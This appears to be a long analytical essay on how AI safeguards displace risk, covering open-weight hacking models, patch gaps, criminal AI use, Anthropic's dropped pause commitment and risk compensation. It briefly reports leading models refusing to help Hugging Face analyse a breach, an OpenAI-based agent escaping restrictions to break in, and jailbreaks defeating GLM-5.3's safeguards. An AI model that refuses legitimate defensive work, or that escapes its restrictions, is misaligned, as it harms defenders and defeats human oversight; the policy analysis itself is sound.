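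Epoch AI used different tests, so the longer gap for GLM-5.3 doesn't show that open-weight models are falling behind again. Closed models had also improved unusually fast in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI had GPT-5.5. AISI warned that no one could predict from its July results whether open-weight models would match that improvement.

Evaluators disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has done so. Barry's figure would put it level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it resembles Mythos Preview in its strong ability to build complete attacks without human help. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored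 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws in software, ahead of two leading closed models, but trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

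A gap in months doesn't translate directly into a gap in effectiveness, which depends on the task. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, shortly before its developer published the weights in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, about 60% of the 28.5 that the best US models completed. In another test, the models had to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The best US models were able to run any code they chose in about 20 of 41 cases. Kimi K3 never was, so on this test it would have been no use to an attacker who needed that ability.

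Neither test measures harm. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Attackers can also compensate for a weaker model by running it more often. If they can safely try again, they may do as much damage with a cheap model that usually fails as with a more reliable, expensive one. AISI found that a long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

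### What a delay is worth

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. During those months, a safeguard on a closed model can keep a new ability from most attackers. But attackers may still exploit any weaknesses that defenders have not fixed by the time an equally capable open-weight model arrives.

Anthropic tried to give them that chance by restricting Mythos Preview to trusted defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Someone still has to write a fix for each one, and users have to receive it.

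Publishing a security fix can help attackers. Many software projects publish code changes before they send the update to users, and anyone who reads the change can work out what was wrong with the old version. Security specialists call the time between publication and update the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap in the Firefox browser. The Epoch AI team gave the model up to 48 hours per attempt and only information that was public when each version came out.

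GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and attacking each version cost about $1,000 in computing. The team had spent more than $100,000 developing and testing the set-up, so a beginner starting from scratch couldn't have done the same for $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in the release of 27 October. A similar effort against Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though the team doesn't consider that strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

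Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but that gap still leaves enough time for an attacker who needs two days. Delaying the spread of an ability by a few months could greatly help a software company, but only if the company uses the delay to shorten the gap.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, states the condition mathematically. Suppose a developer gives a model to selected defenders and releases it publicly after τ years. The head start succeeds if the defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. If μ is the rate at which defenders finish and λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and both rates are constant, then

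chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline for capable attackers is λ = 0.95, an average wait of about 1.05 years. If defenders take six months on average to deploy and have a six-month head start, their chance of success is 52%. Extending the head start to a year raises that chance to 64%, while keeping the six-month head start and cutting the average deployment time to two months raises it to 84%. These rates are illustrative, but they show why faster patching can help more than a longer head start.

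An attacker's wait for a usable model can be longer or shorter than the gap between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight equivalent. A criminal may need weeks after the weights appear to find enough computing power to run a large model. A well-funded government may steal the closed model or copy its abilities long before the open weights appear. The wait also has to be estimated for a particular task, because an open-weight model may be good enough to find flaws but not to carry out a whole attack.

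### What attackers do

Most public evidence from early 2026 suggests that criminals preferred commercial AI services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, found that attackers struggled to develop their own models and relied on established ones. For example, the sellers of a toolkit called Xanthorox advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware, but it ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Google shut down the accounts it found. Criminals also steal and resell the keys that businesses use to pay for AI services, which gives blocked attackers another way to regain access to a commercial model.

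Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that people on criminal forums were increasingly interested in running models themselves, to avoid refusals and account bans. They estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000 and complained that the models made things up. One seller of hacking tools concluded that a local model was "more of a burden than something productive". Many users instead compared commercial services to find the least restrictive. One company's safeguards can therefore push people towards a laxer closed service, which may work almost as well for them.

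VoidLink, the most advanced malware in Check Point's report, was also built with a commercial product. One developer used a coding tool from the Chinese company ByteDance to write the framework, which has more than 88,000 lines of code, and had a working version in under a week.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), an academic study of a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary cybercrime. Most of the AI use it found involved mainstream products, and there were encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting new harms. Unskilled users got little out of AI coding tools and preferred ready-made scripts. If a model refuses to help such users and they return to scripts that work equally well, the refusal doesn't prevent any harm, but the model's help wouldn't have added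 much either.

Other evidence suggests that the supply of unrestricted models is growing. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified more than 11,000 models that third parties had altered to produce harmful content. It also found criminals sharing methods for building cheap alternatives to the malicious AI services on sale. The number of available models is a poor guide to how many attacks they support, since attackers could all use the same few models and leave thousands unused.

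Check Point sells protection against attacks, so it benefits when AI-assisted crime looks serious. Its finding that self-hosted models disappoint criminals is more credible because it doesn't make the threat look worse. Google sells security services and access to Gemini, and its monitoring looks more important if attackers depend on closed models. Google can also see far more of what happens on its own service than on private computers. Hughes and colleagues are university researchers, but they studied the criminal underground and left out governments and serious organised crime.

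These sources may miss the people who matter most. Check Point acknowledges that the most capable attackers leave few traces in open forums. In the invented example above, a researcher who observed only the novices would estimate an offset ratio of 0.1, when the ratio for all attackers is 0.59.

The findings also predate the models that now matter. Google, Check Point and the academic team all published before GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026, and the models in the forum posts that Check Point quotes were far weaker. Attackers may also no longer need to buy hardware. Ament's team paid companies to run GLM-5.3 in the Firefox experiments, and none of them blocked the work. The team had described it as a security exercise, but says that a real attack would otherwise have looked the same. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks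 that involved building a working attack.

Still, Bengio and colleagues expect that many users lack the skill or motive to defeat the safeguards on an open-weight model, and worry mainly about determined attackers. None of these studies tracked where blocked users went, so nobody has measured what share switch to open-weight models.

### When safeguards turn away defenders

Safeguards can also push legitimate users to open-weight models. In July 2026 an AI agent built with OpenAI technology escaped its restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use leading US models to analyse data from the breach. The models refused because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

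The refusals are understandable because analysing an attack involves much of the same material as preparing one, and attackers had recently tricked models by pretending to do defensive work. But a refusal that delays a defender can increase the damage from an attack already under way, and the offset ratio should include this added damage. If a safeguard blocks 100 units of harm, but attackers cause 30 units using other models and delays to defenders add 10, the ratio is 0.4 instead of 0.3.

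Hugging Face found a substitute quickly, as one would expect of a company that hosts such models. A hospital or a small software firm in the same position might not have known where to look. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue says that defenders everywhere need open-weight models, though the company also benefits commercially when people use them. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told AsiaOne that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage.

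Commey models when this is likely. Restricting an AI model gives capable attackers an advantage in access if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. At the baseline rates, 61% of capable attackers would have an equivalent after a year, but only 50% of defenders would, so an immediate public release would give new access to a larger share of defenders than of capable attackers. But it would also help nearly all opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to find substitutes themselves, and nobody could undo it. Commey therefore doesn't conclude that release is better. When the calculations included these effects, each of the four policies compared was best under some assumptions, and the results depended heavily on the range of values considered.

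Trusted access is meant to help defenders without helping everyone else. The developer checks who a customer is and what they do, then gives approved customers a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the breach. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, argued in the same report that US companies should move from the same refusals for every customer to this kind of controlled access.

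This addresses the main weakness of refusals: a model has to judge a stranger from the text of a request. It can make defenders' work easier without making attackers' work easier too. However, it helps only those who enrol, and a company in the middle of a breach can't wait weeks for approval. Small organisations and volunteers who maintain widely used software are the most likely to be left out, and large companies depend on a great deal of their code. A developer could reduce the problem by approving such groups in advance and offering a fast route in emergencies. It would also have to monitor approved accounts, since some people will lie to pass the screening, as Yum warned.

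### Marginal risk and the dispute over GLM-5.3

The question of substitutes also arises when a developer considers publishing a model's weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge an open-weight model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what attackers can already do. According to Commey's summary, they also argued that the freedom to customise these models and the lack of monitoring bring benefits as well as harms.

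Marginal risk and the offset ratio both depend on what freely available models can already do. If one of them already provides some ability, a new open-weight model with the same ability adds little risk, and a closed model's refusal prevents little harm. An evaluator who doesn't compare against existing models will exaggerate both the danger of the release and the value of the refusal. Most evaluators still omit this comparison, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the additional risk from open-weight models unclear.

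The baseline for judging a new release also shifts with each earlier one. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over what was available just before. Each increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by 63%. A developer who compares each model only with its immediate predecessor will never notice the total, so the comparison also needs a fixed starting date. Rival developers may separately add risk by citing a release as a reason to relax their own rules.

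GLM-5.3 has become the main test case. Z.ai published its weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the protected Claude models. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious people can do, though defenders can benefit too. Their tests are good evidence that Claude's safeguards block requests that GLM-5.3 would fulfil, but don't show how many attackers have switched to GLM-5.3.

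Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued a few weeks before the end of October that the fears were exaggerated. He wrote that even if Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April, there would have been more security incidents but the world would have been more or less fine. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and had been available for over a month without much visible change.

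A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October" came next, followed by a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the original view but is nervous about it. Lambert now doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and forced change in how companies maintain software, and gives more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. But Lambert still sees a difference between technology companies working harder to stay secure and public infrastructure failing. The Firefox attack shows how much else an attacker needs, since someone still has to lure victims to the malicious page.

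A quiet first month was weak evidence that GLM-5.3 was harmless, because attackers need time to adopt a tool and victims may not discover a breach for months. The events of October are also weak evidence that it was harmful. A disclosure means only that somebody found a flaw, and defenders with access to closed models had been finding thousands of them. Lambert also points out that cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed, so such thefts are a poor indicator of the models' effects.

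Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all. Check Point first thought a team had built VoidLink, and learned how its developer had made it only because the developer left internal files exposed. Researchers could look at the kind of attack that GLM-5.3 should make easier. If the release mattered, attacks on flaws revealed by recently published fixes should have increased after the weights came out in August, and increased more than crimes such as password theft, where the model is less useful. Closed models were improving over the same months, so even a clear increase would not be entirely due to GLM-5.3. But if careful monitoring found no increase, that would be much stronger evidence for Lambert's view than a month without a disaster.

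## Carbon leakage and safety measures adopted by one developer

If a safety measure makes a model slower, more expensive or later to market, customers and investors who mean no harm may turn to a less careful developer. This closely parallels carbon leakage, which climate economists have studied for decades. When one country taxes carbon, polluting production can move to countries that don't. "Leakage" can also describe any displacement from actors bound by a rule to actors who are not.

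### The leakage rate and its channels

The carbon leakage rate is the rise in emissions outside the regulated area divided by the fall inside it. If a tax cuts a country's emissions by 100 tonnes and raises emissions abroad by 20 tonnes, the rate is 20%. This offset ratio is unusually simple because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from.

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of schemes in which a government caps emissions and firms trade permits to emit. Under these schemes, emissions can leak to other countries in several ways. Regulated firms face higher costs, so they may lose sales to foreign competitors or build their next factory abroad. Regulated countries also burn less fuel, which lowers its world price and encourages other countries to burn more. But regulation can also lead firms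 to develop cleaner technology that spreads abroad, which reduces emissions there and makes leakage negative.

Most estimates of carbon leakage come from economic models that simulate a policy in advance. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates from 25 such studies, mostly about groups of countries or large economies. Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart (2020), in *Carbon Leakage in a Small Open Economy*, modelled a carbon tax in Denmark alone. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, instead used trade records from 49 countries between 2000 and 2020.

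| Source | Method | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Branger and Quirion | Models, without border charges | Typically 5% to 25%, mean 14% |
| Chen and colleagues | Models of emissions trading | −8% to 90%, mean 27% |
| Beck and colleagues | Model of a Danish carbon tax | About 70% |
| *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* | Observed trade in manufactured goods | Median about 3%, mean 14% |

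### Why models and observation differ

Studies of what happened after emissions trading began often find little leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled the best of these studies and found no significant effect on international trade or on emissions that firms shifted between their own sites. In Japan, companies regulated by the Tokyo and Saitama schemes even cut emissions at sites the schemes didn't cover.

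Investment was the clear exception. Regulated firms in Europe and China put more money into places without emissions trading. Firms in China did so within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. These studies counted subsidiaries and investments, not tonnes of carbon dioxide, so their results don't translate directly into a leakage rate.

Chen and colleagues give several reasons for the gap between modelled and observed leakage. The European Union gave vulnerable industries many free permits in the early phases of its scheme, which removed much of the cost that might have driven them abroad. Recessions and changes in demand affect trade more than carbon prices do, so they can hide a small effect from carbon prices. Each observational study also follows only one or two channels of leakage, and none can measure leakage across a whole economy.

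Models can isolate the effect of the carbon price and include many channels of leakage, but their results depend on assumptions about how readily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods. Many also assume that capital can't move between countries, so they leave out investment, where observational studies found the clearest leakage. The low observed figures therefore don't prove that the models overestimate leakage. The figures may be low because free permits worked, or because researchers measured trade before new factories had changed it.

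### Two leaks in sequence

Denmark's 70% leakage rate depends largely on international climate policies, so it is weak evidence that a small country's efforts mostly leak away in general. When Beck and colleagues removed those policies from their model, the rate was only about 20%. Most of the difference came from the European emissions trading scheme, because when Danish firms need fewer permits, firms elsewhere in Europe can use some of the spare ones.

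Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2021), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, give a formula for national policies that operate inside a shared carbon market:

share of the national cut that survives = (1 − L) × (1 − W).

L is the share of a national emissions cut that leaks to neighbours in the same market while the permit price stays constant. W, which economists call the waterbed effect, is the share of the remaining cut that is offset because lower demand makes permits cheaper and other firms then emit more. W is 0 under a simple carbon tax with no cap. Under a fixed cap on total emissions it is 1, so a national policy does not reduce total emissions in the long run, whatever the value of L.

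Suppose the Netherlands adds its own carbon price for power stations, and their emissions fall by 100 tonnes. The country imports more electricity, so power stations next door emit 40 tonnes more (L = 0.4), leaving a net cut of 60 tonnes. If the shared market offsets half of this (W = 0.5), the final cut is 30 tonnes and the offset ratio is 0.7. Adding L and W would wrongly give 0.9, because the second leak applies only to the 60 tonnes left after the first.

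A pause by one AI developer could also leak twice. Suppose the developer cancels a project that would have used 100,000 chips. Rivals gain some of its customers and buy 40,000 more chips to serve them. The other 60,000 chips become cheaper or easier to get, and other companies take up half of them. In total, AI companies use 30,000 fewer chips. If manufacturers were already selling every chip they could make, W would be close to 1 for a while, and the pause would mainly change who used the chips and how carefully.

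These numbers are invented. Denmark's figures can't replace them because AI developers have no shared cap on risk like the European cap on emissions, and because the harm from a chip depends on what its owner does with it.

### The alignment tax

The money, speed or capability a developer gives up to make a model safer is often called the alignment tax. Testing can delay a launch, filters use computing power, and some defences reduce accuracy, as differential privacy did in the poisoning experiments. If rivals don't give up as much, they can offer a cheaper or more capable product.

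Consider a developer with 100 customers, each of whom faces 10 units of risk a year from its model's mistakes. A new safeguard lowers this to 6 units but makes the model slower, and ten customers leave for a rival whose model exposes each of them to 12 units. Total risk falls from 1,000 units to 660, instead of the 600 it would have reached if everyone had stayed. The displaced risk is 60 units and the offset ratio is 0.15 (60/400). More than two-thirds of the customers would have to leave for the safeguard to increase total risk.

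This calculation suits harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. It works poorly for the risk that a careless company will be the first to build an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe. Customer numbers affect that risk mainly because revenue pays for research, and investors can speed up a rival before any customers move. If AI resembles carbon in this respect, investment may leak to rivals before usage does, and a study of usage alone would miss that shift.

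Safety measures can also give a developer a net advantage. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and that early investment in safety can prepare a company for later regulation. Customers willingly pay for some kinds of safety, such as assurance that a model won't delete their files, but they have less reason to pay for safeguards against someone else using it to build a pathogen.

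### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy committed the company to stricter safeguards as its models became more capable, and to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. The company ended the pause commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says the result could be a less safe world, which amounts to an offset ratio above 1.

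That is a much stronger claim than that some risk would leak. Under the earlier formula, offset ratio = s × h, if rivals replaced 60% of the work that a paused developer gave up, their work would have to be at least 1.7 times as dangerous for the pause to do net harm. Lost safety research would lower that threshold, and any research the company did during the pause would raise it. Anthropic gives no such estimate. The leakage it describes is a forecast, since it writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, repeats this.

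Anthropic (2026) also gives practical reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. For example, the research organisation RAND calls its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". But Anthropic had introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and "at reasonable costs". It kept those safeguards, so the case for leakage depends on stronger measures that no developer has yet tried.

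Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They first viewed the change negatively but became more positive, partly because Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on overall risk. They still think that dropping the commitment makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

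Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has contained catastrophic risk, but Anthropic hasn't matched them. A delay should cause little leakage in either situation, though Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either applies.

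### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Other companies have made similar exceptions for safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models when assessing the risk of their own. Anthropic's 2024 framework already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind said it might adjust security for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Meta's critical threshold covered only threats that its own model would "uniquely enable".

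OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework containing this clause as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

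Removing a safeguard also removes the net reduction in risk it provided, so OpenAI could drop one without meaningfully raising overall risk only if the offset ratio was already close to 1. That might be true for a determined attacker who can easily switch models. It is unlikely for the harms that Williams, Dreksler and colleagues emphasise, such as a chatbot worsening a user's mental health. These harms grow with the number of people using a risky model, and people whom a chatbot protects from them don't usually seek them out elsewhere.

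The companies would also have trouble checking whether the conditions hold. Anthropic was unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and a company knows less about a rival's model than about its own. It may not see all of the rival's safeguards and may wrongly conclude that there are none.

A company can promise to remain safer than its rival and still weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose three companies each receive 100 harmful requests and block 90, so 30 get through in total. If one company starts blocking only 50, the total rises to 70. If the other two respond by blocking only 55 each, it rises to 140, even though both still block more than the first. If every user blocked by those two then tried the first company, which still blocks half, their response would raise the total from 160 to 195. This increase is smaller because some of the requests they stopped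 blocking would have succeeded at the first company anyway.

### A possible test in June 2026

Nobody can observe leakage from a pause that hasn't happened, but a forced withdrawal is a partial substitute. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July.

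Usage records from those weeks could show how many customers moved to Anthropic's older models, to other closed models or to open-weight ones, and how many returned in July. A service that offers several companies' models would be a good source, since its records could cover the same customer throughout. Researchers would have to allow for earlier trends and for the release of GLM-5.2 in the same month.

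The result would show the rate of switching but not the relative harm of the substitutes. The withdrawal also removed two products suddenly and completely, whereas an alignment tax usually makes a product somewhat worse. The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to reveal much about investment.

### Imitation and self-interest

One company's safety measures can also spread to others, which is the opposite of leakage. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, and that the principles behind these frameworks informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

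Anthropic benefits from this account, but Williams and Freund, who work at a separate research organisation, also say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. It is less clear how much these frameworks improved safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that they "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. Anthropic's better evidence is that some companies introduced filters similar to its own to guard against biological weapons.

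If a measure has an offset ratio of 0.3, 70% of its gross risk reduction remains. If rivals then copy the measure and reduce risk by another 40% of that gross figure, the total benefit is 110% of it. Denmark's climate law also aims to set an example. Beck and colleagues point out that a country that moves its polluting industry abroad doesn't show others how to cut emissions cheaply. Similarly, a developer that makes a model safe and competitive sets a more persuasive example than one that loses most of its customers.

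Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable transparency. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. A full estimate of its effects would have to include any weakening by other companies that follow Anthropic, as well as any leakage the change avoids.

Companies that make the leakage argument also benefit from it, since it excuses them from costs. Branger and Quirion write that carbon leakage has been one of the main arguments against ambitious climate policy, but they found that studies of actual outcomes had revealed no evidence of it when they wrote. Self-interest doesn't make a company wrong, and Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the collective problem is real. But a company that wants to weaken a safeguard because of leakage should have to estimate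 the leakage, and someone without a stake in the answer should check the estimate.

### Comparing the remedies

A rule that covers more countries and companies leaves fewer places for a risk to move. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowered the leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. One study estimated that leakage through competition would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. A rule that leaves out the most likely substitute may still leak badly, however many others join. For AI, that means including the developers closest to the frontier in every major country. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, and that countries coordinate their standards.

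Border adjustments charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, so foreign producers gain less from lax rules. Branger and Quirion found that these charges reduce leakage by about 6 percentage points, other things being equal. The charges don't stop cheaper fuel from encouraging consumption abroad. The nearest equivalent for AI would be requiring every model sold in a country to meet the same safety standard, wherever its developer is based. This would protect careful developers only in that market, and it would be hard to enforce against someone who downloads an open-weight model.

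Cheaper safety methods reduce the reason to leave and can work without an international agreement. They are also easier for other developers to copy. Anthropic, for instance, promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at comparable or lower cost.

Perino and colleagues give another reason to prefer this approach. They find that policies restricting polluting production cause positive leakage within a carbon market, sometimes above 100%, because neighbours produce more to make up the shortfall. Policies such as support for renewable energy cause negative leakage, because the new clean supply also replaces polluting imports. A pause resembles a restriction on production, since rivals can serve the developer's customers. A safer model that is just as capable and no more expensive resembles renewable energy, since it can win customers from less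 careful developers. Cheaper safety could still lead its developer to take more risks elsewhere, and it helps little with safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

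## When safer systems are used more dangerously

A developer that finds a better way to make AI systems safe may respond by releasing a more powerful system, or by letting customers use its systems for riskier tasks. Economists use the term risk compensation when people use a system more dangerously because it has become safer. This could cancel the benefit of a safety measure even if only one company built AI, because it doesn't require a careless rival.

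### Road safety and motor racing

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no such effect. Trammell (2024) acknowledges this in *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that uses AI as its main example.

Trammell gives two reasons for taking the idea seriously anyway. The first is that drivers would obviously take more care if governments banned seat belts and steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at the driver's chest. The second is that compensation may take years to appear, because drivers have to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits, and governments have to adjust speed limits. The spike example shows only that people respond to a huge change in danger. A delay could explain why a study missed an effect,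 but it isn't evidence that the effect exists.

The evidence looks stronger in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, which Sobel and Nesbit studied in 2007 and Pope and Tollison in 2010. Trammell suggests that racing drivers compensate more because going slightly faster can greatly improve their chance of winning. Most people on ordinary roads have much less to gain from driving recklessly.

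### Trammell's model of a single developer

In Trammell's model, people outside an AI company first do an amount of safety work, S. The company then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

P = e^(−C/S).

Survival is certain if C is 0. It becomes less likely as C rises, and more likely as S rises if C stays the same.

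The developer's utility is 0 after a catastrophe and C + k if everyone survives. Here k is how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Its expected utility is therefore

e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

Raising C slightly increases the second factor by a proportion 1/(C + k) per unit and reduces the first by a proportion 1/S. The developer does best where the two are equal, which gives C + k = S, or

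C = S − k.

If S is no greater than k, the developer does best by deploying nothing, and survival is certain. Once S exceeds k, putting the developer's choice into the survival formula gives

P = e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(k/S − 1).

If k is positive, the probability of survival falls as S rises, so safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. If k is 0, it stays at 0.37 however much safety work people do. It rises with S only if k is negative, meaning that the developer considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

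Suppose k is 1. At S = 1 the developer deploys nothing and everyone survives. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1, and the risk of catastrophe is 39%. At S = 4 it chooses C = 3, and the risk rises to 53%. If it had kept C at 1 when S doubled from 2 to 4, the risk would have fallen to 22%, a gross reduction of 17 percentage points. The displaced risk is the 31-point difference between 53% and 22%, and the offset ratio is 31/17, or about 1.8.

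Trammell explains this by treating safety work like a price cut, because the developer gives up less of its chance of survival for a given gain in capability. Doubling S would let the developer double C without raising the chance of a catastrophe. In the example, the developer triples C because it has become less cautious. The life it would have had without AI makes up half of what it stands to lose at C = 1 but only a quarter at C = 3, and AI provides the rest.

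The argument doesn't depend on the exponential formula. If survival is 1 − C²/S, which makes the first small steps in capability almost harmless, a developer with k = 0 always chooses a survival probability of two-thirds. The developer isn't making a mistake, either. When S goes from 2 to 4, its expected utility rises from about 1.2 to 1.9, and anyone with the same preferences would welcome the change. Safety work backfires here only for people who value survival more than the developer does.

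### What happens when capability has a ceiling

In the model, the developer can always gain more by raising C. Trammell considers this unrealistic, since more capable systems cost more to build and any system can only be so useful at a given time. The table keeps k at 1 and compares the original results with those when C can't exceed 2.

| Safety work (S) | C, no limit | Survival, no limit | C, limit of 2 | Survival, limit of 2 |
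|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.51 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.82 |

With the limit, survival falls until S reaches 3, because the developer uses the extra safety to deploy more capability. Survival then rises, because the developer has no use for more capability and all further safety work reduces the risk.

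Trammell finds the same pattern in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Making planes safe enough for ordinary passengers therefore increased the number of accidents. Later improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. Reckless flying might save passengers a few minutes and let them pay slightly less for a ticket.

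The sharp turn at S = 3 comes from the simple way the model imposes the limit. Trammell expects that in reality safety improvements would always encourage a little more risk-taking, even near the limit. The effect should be strongest when fear of an accident keeps a developer far below the level it would otherwise choose.

In 2024 Trammell thought that such fears were barely holding AI companies back, but that this might change as systems became more powerful. A commenter on the essay thought developers might never show much restraint, in which case they would have little to relax as systems became safer, and safety work would simply help. There has been at least one clear case of restraint since then. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. Better safeguards against misuse could persuade a company to release a model like that to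 everyone, which would undo part of the safeguards' benefit.

### Timing and mistaken beliefs

Timing also matters. If a developer has already settled on C when outside researchers improve its safety, their work can only help. In practice, developers adjust after a delay, and the risk is lower until they do. Trammell therefore recommends working on safety problems where developers will take a long time to respond, but points out that the delay also makes compensation hard to measure. A researcher who sees no change in release plans a month after publishing a paper has learned very little about the paper's eventual effect.

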